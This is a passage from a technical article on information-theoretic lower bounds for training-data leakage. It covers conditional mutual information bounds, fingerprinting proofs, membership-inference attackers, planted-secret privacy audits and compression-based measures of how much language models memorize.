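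A successful membership attack gives a lower bound on CMI. Suppose a decoder sees the model and the candidates, and guesses each coin wrongly with probability p. Since CMI = n − H(V|M,C), and the bit-by-bit argument limits H(V|M,C) to n · h(p),

CMI ≥ n · (1 − h(p))

Putting this minimum into the generalization bound shows the smallest gap that the bound could ever certify:

| Attacker's accuracy on each pair | Minimum CMI per example (bits) | Smallest gap the bound could certify (points) |
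|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 20 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 51 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 86 |
| 100% | 1 | none (the limit is 118) |

If an attacker guesses membership correctly 90% of the time, the CMI bound allows a generalization gap of 86 points, even if the actual gap is one point.

### A model that generalizes but reveals its sample

Livni asked whether any learner for stochastic convex optimization could reach the best error rate, about 1/√n, with a CMI well below √n. An example shows why this is difficult.

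Suppose each training example is a list of a million entries, each either +0.001 or −0.001, so its length is 1. Each position in the list favors one sign, which appears there 55% of the time. The loss is minus the dot product of the model and the example (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The best possible model of length 1 has an average loss of −0.10. The learner averages 100 examples and rescales the result to length 1. Its average loss is about −0.07 on new examples and −0.14 on its training examples.

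The gap is only 0.07, for a loss that ranges from −1 to 1. But a million small independent terms nearly cancel out, so the loss on an individual example is typically within about 0.001 of its average. Anyone with the model can therefore tell a training example from a new one by computing its loss. CMI is almost exactly 100 bits, the maximum. For losses of this kind the CMI bound is √(5.5 · CMI/n), which gives 2.35, more than the largest possible gap of 2.

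Attias and colleagues prove that for this loss, if d is at least proportional to n² · log n, every learner with an excess error of at most ε has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution. An error of 1/√n therefore requires a CMI of order n, which answers Livni's question. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as a fixed parabola, learning takes only about 1/ε examples and the minimum CMI is of order 1/ε.

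Both results have matching upper bounds. If a learner uses only as many examples as it needs and ignores the rest, its CMI is at most the number it used. More data therefore makes the generalization bound useful again, but using it to certify a gap of about ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples, while 1/ε² are enough to learn. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

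### Fingerprinting

The proofs by Livni and by Attias and colleagues use fingerprinting, a technique that began with codes for tracing pirated copies of digital data. Privacy researchers adopted it to show that accurate statistics reveal who is in a dataset.

The version that Livni uses, due to Kamath and colleagues, concerns a coin whose flips Zᵢ are +1 or −1. The average flip, P, is an unknown number drawn uniformly between −1/3 and 1/3. For any estimate G of P based on n flips,

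E[w · (G − P) · Σ(Zᵢ − P)] + E[(G − P)²] ≥ 1/27

where E is the average over all the randomness and w is a positive weight that depends only on P. Someone who ignores the flips and always guesses zero has a squared error of exactly 1/27. A better estimator has a smaller second term, so the first term has to make up the difference. That term measures how far the estimate shares the sample's own random errors. An accurate estimate must therefore be correlated with the particular flips it came from.

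Livni derives a lower bound on information from this correlation without using Fano's inequality. If X lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero, Y has a mean square of at most 1, and the mean of XY is β, then I(X;Y) is at least 0.18 · β⁴ bits. Livni applies this to each entry and adds the results, so the final bound grows with d.

Attias and colleagues instead count how many examples share the correlation. They give each candidate a score that measures how well it matches the model, after subtracting the average example and giving less biased entries more weight. Fingerprinting shows that the training examples' scores add up to at least about ε, and a separate argument shows that the squares of those scores add up to at most about ε⁴. If only a few examples made up the total, their scores would be so large that the sum of squares would exceed its limit, so at least about ε²/ε⁴ = 1/ε² examples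 must have noticeably high scores. Similarly, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares also add up to 10, there must be at least ten of them.

The large number of entries keeps the scores of unused candidates close to zero, so an attacker who knows the data distribution can label a candidate "used in training" whenever its score is high. Attias and colleagues prove that this attacker identifies on the order of 1/ε² training examples with constant probability, and that the chance of wrongly labeling any of n unused candidates can be as small as desired if d is large enough. If the learner uses about 1/ε² examples, the attacker identifies a constant fraction of them.

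With the constants in the proof, that fraction is at most about one example in 830. The CMI bound then can't fall below some fixed positive value as n grows, but the proof doesn't show that this value is as large as the 2.35 in the example above.

### How identified examples become bits

Attias and colleagues derive a lower bound on CMI from high scores by using Fano's inequality for some of the coins and direct counting for the rest. A pair is identified if exactly one member has a high score. Anyone with the model and the candidates can see which pairs are identified.

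The remaining uncertainty about the coins, H(V|M,C), is at most the sum of two parts:

- For pairs that are not identified, each coin has at most one bit of uncertainty. On average, this part is at most n minus the expected number of identified pairs.
- For identified pairs, the decoder names the member with the high score. It is wrong only if an unused candidate has a high score. If the probability that this happens anywhere is q, Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty about all these coins together to 1 + n · q bits.

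Subtracting both parts from n gives

CMI ≥ (expected number of identified pairs) − 1 − n · q

In their construction, q is at most of order 1/n², so each identified pair adds almost a full bit.

Suppose an attacker identifies 300 of 1,000 pairs on average and has a 0.1% chance of making any mistake among them. The formula gives 300 − 1 − 1 = 298 bits. If the attacker also had to guess the other 700 pairs at random, its overall accuracy would be 65%, and the formula n · (1 − h(p)) would give only 66 bits, because it doesn't account for the attacker knowing which of its guesses are reliable.

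The paper misstates Fano's inequality by multiplying the error probability by H(V) instead of the logarithm of the number of values. This version doesn't always hold. For the bank's security codes, always guessing the default leaves 0.18 bits of uncertainty, but the misstated formula would allow at most 0.08. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the next step replaces H(V) with n, which is large enough for the correct version too.

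### How many parameters the argument needs

The condition that d is at least of order n² · log n requires over a billion parameters for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) reduces this requirement to roughly n parameters for learners with the best possible error rate.

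A minimum CMI proportional to n is possible only if the number of parameters is at least about n/log n. This is because, as Livni notes, a learner can round its model to a point on a finite grid without losing much accuracy. With 100 parameters and rounding that adds at most 0.01 to the loss, the grid needs at most 201^100 points, so the rounded model carries at most 765 bits, even if the learner trained on a million examples.

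Voitovych and colleagues also connect the result to differential privacy. For models whose length is measured in the ordinary way, they prove that any learner more accurate than the best private learner by a logarithmic factor reveals on the order of 1/ε² training examples. With 10,000 examples and a million parameters, the best private learner has an excess error of about 0.1 and the best learner overall about 0.01, again ignoring constants. A learner that reaches 0.01 must reveal a constant fraction of its sample, while a private learner at 0.1 need not reveal any. With 10,000 parameters, both limits are about 0.01, so privacy barely increases the error and the theorem doesn't imply that learners must reveal anything.

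This sharp division doesn't hold for every learning problem. For thresholds on an infinite range of numbers, no differentially private learner exists and leakage in bits has no upper limit. Yet Voitovych and colleagues show that a learner can learn thresholds while letting an attacker identify only a small, fixed number of training examples. For instance, a learner that outputs its smallest positive example mainly exposes that example.

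### Other measures of leakage

Some later generalization bounds replace CMI with smaller quantities. One such quantity is the sum of the information about each coin when the observer sees only that coin's pair of candidates. Attias and colleagues show that the minimum of this sum is still of order 1/ε².

Another version, loss-difference CMI, counts only what the difference in loss between the two members of each pair reveals. It doesn't help in the example with a million entries, where the losses alone identify every training example. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) finds that, with or without noise added to the differences, a lower bound of order n again needs about n parameters, up to a logarithmic factor.

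Bounds based on maximal leakage limit the probability of a large generalization gap, not just the average gap. In an example from Liu and colleagues, with 10,000 training examples and a maximal leakage of 60 bits, the gap exceeds 5 percentage points in fewer than one in 2,000 training runs. But maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, so every lower bound on I(S;M) is also a lower bound on maximal leakage.

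### Compressing the model

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi keep CMI but apply it to a compressed copy of the model. They multiply the model's parameters by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers, add noise, and use the same matrix to expand the result to full size. If the original and the copy have nearly the same generalization gap, a small CMI for the copy is enough to prove that the original generalizes.

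For the loss that Attias and colleagues use, this limits the gap to 8/√n for every learner and any number of parameters. With 10,000 examples the limit is 0.08, while the ordinary CMI bound can stay at 2.35. Other methods had already established the 1/√n rate, so the main achievement is recovering it from CMI. The compression takes place only in the proof, so if a developer releases the original model, an attacker can still identify its training examples.

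A developer could release the compressed copy instead. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that, for this loss, the copy can have nearly the same gap and still protect membership, even from an attacker who knows the random matrix. They use the version of Fano's inequality that counts near misses as successes. If an attacker could recover clearly more than half of the coins, CMI would have to be of order n, but the compressed copy carries too little information for that. An attacker who finds a constant fraction of the training examples must therefore also wrongly flag many unused candidates.

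In the example with a million entries, reducing the model to ten numbers and expanding it again would leave its average loss on new examples at about −0.07, give or take 0.04 depending on the random matrix. But the loss on individual examples would vary by about 0.32, which hides most of the 0.07 difference between training and new examples. The same attack would pick the right member of a pair about 56% of the time, instead of almost always.

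The copy does this by exceeding the limit on the model's length. In the example, its length is about 316 instead of 1. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that it is why their theorem doesn't contradict the lower bound. The extra length doesn't increase the loss here because the loss depends only on the product of the model and the example, and the random parts of that product cancel out on average.

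Attias and colleagues also have a theorem for learners that may exceed the length limit, which uses a modified loss that grows with the excess length. This loss would penalize the copy by about 315 on every example. Shrinking the copy to length 1 wouldn't help, because its average loss would then be about −0.0002, hardly better than that of a model of all zeros. Compression can therefore hide membership when nothing penalizes a very long model, but when the length limit matters, an accurate learner with enough parameters still has to reveal part of its sample.

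## Can the argument measure leakage from a real trained model?

It can, if the experimenter controls the training. The proofs so far derived the decoder's error from a guarantee about the model's accuracy. An experimenter can measure the error without that guarantee by planting random secrets in the training data and counting how often a decoder recovers them. This gives a lower bound on leakage for one training procedure and one kind of secret.

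### Planting secrets

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a training procedure leaks about short codes in its data.

1. The developer lists 1,024 possible codes and picks one uniformly at random, so H(V) = 10 bits.
2. The code goes into the training data in a fixed sentence, such as "The door code is …", and the developer trains a model.
3. A decoder examines the model and names one code. A simple decoder compares the probabilities that the model gives to the 1,024 versions of the sentence and names the code in the most probable one.
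4. The developer repeats the experiment with a fresh code and a fresh training run each time, until there are 200 models.
5. The developer calculates an upper confidence limit on the error probability p and puts it into Fano's inequality.

Suppose the decoder names the right code for 180 of the 200 models. The observed error rate of 10% would give 8.53 bits, as in the quiz. But the true p could be higher, because 200 runs are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent trials is likely to fall below its true value. With probability at least 1 − α,

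p ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

For α = 5% and n = 200, the second term is 0.087. With 95% confidence, p is therefore at most 18.7%, and

I(V;M) ≥ 10 − 0.69 − 1.87 = 7.4 bits

The 95% means at most one such experiment in 20 would produce a limit below the true p. As in the quiz, an upper limit on p is enough.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it is cautious when each trial is simply right or wrong. An exact binomial calculation finds the largest p that would still produce 20 or fewer errors at least 5% of the time. This lowers the limit to 14.2% and raises the bound to 8.0 bits. The two methods compare as follows:

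| Models | Correct guesses | Hoeffding limit on p | Bound (bits) | Exact limit on p | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 27.4% | 6.4 | 13.9% | 8.0 |
| 200 | 180 | 18.7% | 7.4 | 14.2% | 8.0 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 12.7% | 8.2 | 11.2% | 8.4 |

For the calculation to hold, the developer must choose the decoder before seeing the 200 models, but can tune it on other models. Runs in which the decoder refuses to guess count as errors. The number of runs must not depend on the results so far. If the rest of the training data is the same in all 200 runs, the result describes leakage given that data.

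### Many secrets in one model

Planting 200 codes in one model takes much less compute than training 200 models. But the guesses then share a training run, so a confidence calculation that treats them as 200 independent trials is invalid.

Suppose a procedure memorizes every planted code in half of its runs and none in the other half, depending on a random setting. When it memorizes the codes, the decoder gets all 200 right. The exact method would then put p below 1.5% and certify 9.7 bits per code, although the true average is about 5. This false result would occur in half of all experiments rather than 5% of them.

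One run can still support a weaker conclusion if the developer sets a threshold in advance, such as at least 180 correct guesses. If runs passed this threshold less than 5% of the time, it would be surprising for the only run to pass. So with 95% confidence, the probability of passing is at least 5%. A blind guesser would pass with a probability of about 2^−1,710. The earlier formula for acceptable guesses, (1 − p) · log(1/q) − h(p), then gives

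0.05 × 1,710 − 0.29 = 85 bits

for all 200 codes together. Treating the guesses as independent would have given nearly 1,500. The valid bound is much lower because one run can't rule out a procedure that leaks this much only one time in 20.

A compromise is to train 200 models with 50 codes in each. Each model's share of wrong guesses lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the others, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If the average share is 10%, the limit is again 18.7%. Since the codes are independent, their bounds add up to 372 bits per model.

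*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses a similar calculation to test claims of differential privacy. A coin flip decides whether each of many specially made examples, called canaries, goes into the training data. Differential privacy limits how much information a guess can carry about its coin flip, and Fano's inequality turns that limit into a minimum error rate. With a privacy parameter of 1, for instance, nobody can guess the flips with an error rate below about 27%. If the upper confidence limit on the observed error rate is 18.7%, the privacy claim is probably false. In a case study, the method detected a faulty version of DP-SGD that added too little noise.

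The calculation assumes that errors on different canaries are independent, which separate training runs ensure. According to Xiang and colleagues, a single run works well only if it contains at least as many independent sources of privacy noise as there are canaries. Their example is a mechanism that adds separate noise to every entry of a long list, with each canary affecting a different entry. In ordinary training, all the canaries affect the same weights, so one can interfere with the recovery of another.

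Other privacy audits allow for this dependence. In the method of *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), an auditor guesses which canaries were in the training data and may abstain on some. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that the canaries' scores are correlated because they all come from the same model, so the usual binomial calculation doesn't apply. The audit instead relies on a limit that differential privacy places on the chance of many correct guesses. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor guesses which one canary in each set was used in training.

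These audits give lower bounds on the privacy parameters, not on mutual information, and the two can be very different. A procedure that reveals someone's membership in one run out of a million violates the strictest form of differential privacy at every parameter value, but its average leakage is almost zero.

### Applications without retraining

Most researchers cannot train a large language model 200 times. Three studies from 2026 avoid retraining by applying Fano's inequality to a hidden variable that changes with each prompt, image or document. None of them measures how much information a model's weights carry about its training data.

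| Study | Hidden variable V | In place of M | What the information concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues (February) | The correct word, out of about 50 | The candidate word that the model ranks highest | A prompt |
| *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (July) | The training image behind a noisy image | A patch of the noisy image | Training data, as seen through the patch |
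| Hu and colleagues (September) | Sensitive details in a document | The de-identified text | A released text |

In the first study, every trial is a new prompt to the same model, so it is easy to run hundreds of trials. The earlier figure of 0.64 bits assumes that the true success rate equals the observed one, 25.5% of 800 trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate could be as high as 78.8%, which lowers the bound to 0.47 bits. This assumes that the trials are independent and the candidate words equally likely. Karim and colleagues also tested prompts with 1,024 tokens of filler, where the model never gave the right answer. When they repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, the model was right in 399 of 400 trials. The same calculation gives at least 4.9 bits out of a possible 5.64.

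Routing efficiency is the information in the model's answer divided by the information in its internal activations. Fano's inequality can't determine this ratio, because it gives only a lower bound on each quantity. Proving that information is lost between the activations and the answer requires an upper bound on the information in the answer, which would take a detailed record of how often the model confuses each pair of words.

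The July study analyzes an idealized diffusion model that computes each pixel from only a patch of the noisy image. From the patch, the model calculates how likely each training image is to be the source. With 50,000 equally likely training images, a patch that identifies the source perfectly must carry at least 15.6 bits of information about it, which is the source's entropy. Fano's inequality doesn't prove the converse, that a patch with 15.6 bits of information always identifies the source.

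The researchers prove the converse separately for large datasets and high-dimensional patches, under a mild condition on the data. In this limit, the remaining uncertainty is 15.6 bits minus the information in the patch, until the uncertainty reaches zero and the model memorizes. Each additional bit in the patch therefore doubles the number of training images needed to avoid memorization.

The idealized model's probabilities give the remaining uncertainty directly, so no one has to estimate a decoder's error. For real photographs, however, the researchers could calculate only an upper bound on the information in a patch. The idealized model accurately predicted the images from real networks when those networks had made about 10 to 30 passes through the training data, but it was less accurate after more passes. It also leaves out other effects of a network's design and training.

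Hu and colleagues use a confidence limit to decide whether to release a de-identified text. A local language model makes at least 75 guesses at the sensitive details, and the text passes only if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is at most 5%. They state that passing certifies at least 0.06 bits of leakage for a detail with 100 equally likely values. This is wrong because a lower bound on leakage needs a lower limit on the success rate, and the test provides an upper one. For example, a text passes if all 75 guesses are wrong, and those guesses provide no evidence of leakage.

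The guesses also concern one fixed text. If the text has five sensitive details, the attacker guesses each one 15 times. An attacker that always answers "Boston" would be right all 15 times about a patient from Boston, even if the text doesn't mention any place. A valid estimate of p would need to average over many texts with freshly drawn details. The benchmark could support such an experiment, since all its sensitive values are synthetic.

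The choice of attacker also has a large effect. On 290 texts before de-identification, the local model recovered 49% of the details and a stronger model recovered 67%. For a detail with 100 equally likely values, these success rates would give lower bounds of 2.3 and 3.5 bits.

### Text found in one deployed model

Suppose a chatbot prints a real person's phone number. Nobody drew this number from a known distribution before training, so its entropy H(V), and therefore the mutual information, has no definite value. H(V) would be 33.2 bits if the number were ten uniformly random digits, lower if the area code was predictable, and zero if the number was the same in every dataset that could have occurred.

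The number may not even come from the training data. *How much do language models memorize?* points out that a suitable prompt can make a language model produce almost any string. A model can also answer an arithmetic question correctly without having seen it. In the paper's experiments with large deduplicated datasets, models completed passages from the training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so the researchers attribute the successful completions to generalization.

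If the developer planted a random ten-digit number and the decoder outputs it on its only try, the model almost certainly contains the number, since a blind guess would succeed once in ten billion attempts. But a single run gives only a rough estimate of the training procedure's average success rate. With 95% confidence, that rate is at least 5%, which guarantees only 0.05 × 33.2 − 0.29 = 1.4 bits of mutual information.

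### Measuring memorization by compression

Compression offers a way to measure how much a particular model has memorized about a particular text. A language model assigns every text a probability, and a compression program can use the model to store a text of probability r in about log(1/r) bits. *How much do language models memorize?* first measures the text's compressed length when the program uses only a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language. It then measures the compressed length when the program can also use the trained model, if that makes the result shorter. The difference is the amount that the trained model has memorized.

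To find out how much information a model can store, the researchers trained small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, giving it 64 × 11 = 704 bits of entropy. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it has memorized 604 bits. Generalization can't explain the reduction because random sequences have no patterns to learn.

As the datasets grew, total memorization levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the amount of information in 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average memorization only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The researchers describe their results as lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

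For random data, this method is closely related to the decoding argument. If a decoder gives a probability to every possible value of V, the average compressed length can't be less than H(V|M). Therefore

I(V;M) ≥ H(V) − average compressed length

This holds on average over random datasets and training runs. When the program switches between two models, it needs at most one more bit per sequence to record which model it used.

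A bound of this kind can be much stronger than Fano's, because the decoder reports all its probabilities, not just one guess. In the earlier example, a model stored a list of 20 values out of 1,024, one of which was right. A decoder that gives each of the 20 a probability of 1/20 needs log 20 = 4.32 bits to encode the right value, so the bound is the full 5.68 bits of information, compared with 0.21 bits from a single guess.

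Nobody knows the true distribution of real text, so the measured leakage depends on the reference model used in its place. The better the reference model predicts the text, the less of it counts as memorization. *TRAP* (2026) compares many measures of memorization and finds that they differ mainly in the reference they use.

Other measurements of capacity differ from 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports an earlier finding of 2 bits per parameter when training repeats each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it repeats each fact 100 times. The paper's own experiments measure how large a model must be to memorize a given number of items perfectly, and don't estimate a constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorize random labels. The figure of 3.6 therefore describes one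 type of model, task and training schedule. This matters for work such as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to link a model's factual knowledge to its size.

### Upper limits, rare leaks and other secrets

A low reading from any of these methods may only mean that the decoder is weak. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the compression measure to adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. In one experiment, training reduced the compressed length of new random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, because the adapter had learned the general statistics of the random tokens. But no training sequence fell below the 704 bits needed to encode it without any model, so the reading was zero.

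Searching for a secret with a limited number of prompts has the same weakness. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) reports an experiment with planted secrets in which testing a random 256 of 4,096 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of the cases where one existed.

Measured capacity isn't an upper limit either. A 16-bit parameter could in principle carry up to 16 bits, even if ordinary training stores only 3.6. A useful upper limit has to come from the design of the training procedure, as in Guo and colleagues' work on private training.

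Experiments with planted secrets can also miss rare but severe leaks. Suppose a procedure copies the code into the model in plain text in one run out of 1,000. An experiment with 200 models would miss this 82% of the time. Even a perfect measurement would find an average leakage of only 0.01 bits. The number of bits also doesn't measure the harm, since a door code and a medical diagnosis can have the same entropy.

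The result applies only to secrets that resemble the planted ones in distribution, wording and number of repetitions. If a developer filters long numbers out of the training data, a test with planted numbers may find no leakage while the model still reveals names and addresses. A test that repeats each secret 100 times gives little evidence about whether the model leaks a secret that appears once.

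The distribution of the codes matters even when their format is identical. The 7.4 bits in the first example depend on a uniform choice among 1,024 codes. At the bank where 99% of customers keep the default, a model can carry at most 0.18 bits about a customer's code. To measure leakage about the bank's codes, the developer would have to draw the planted codes from the same distribution.
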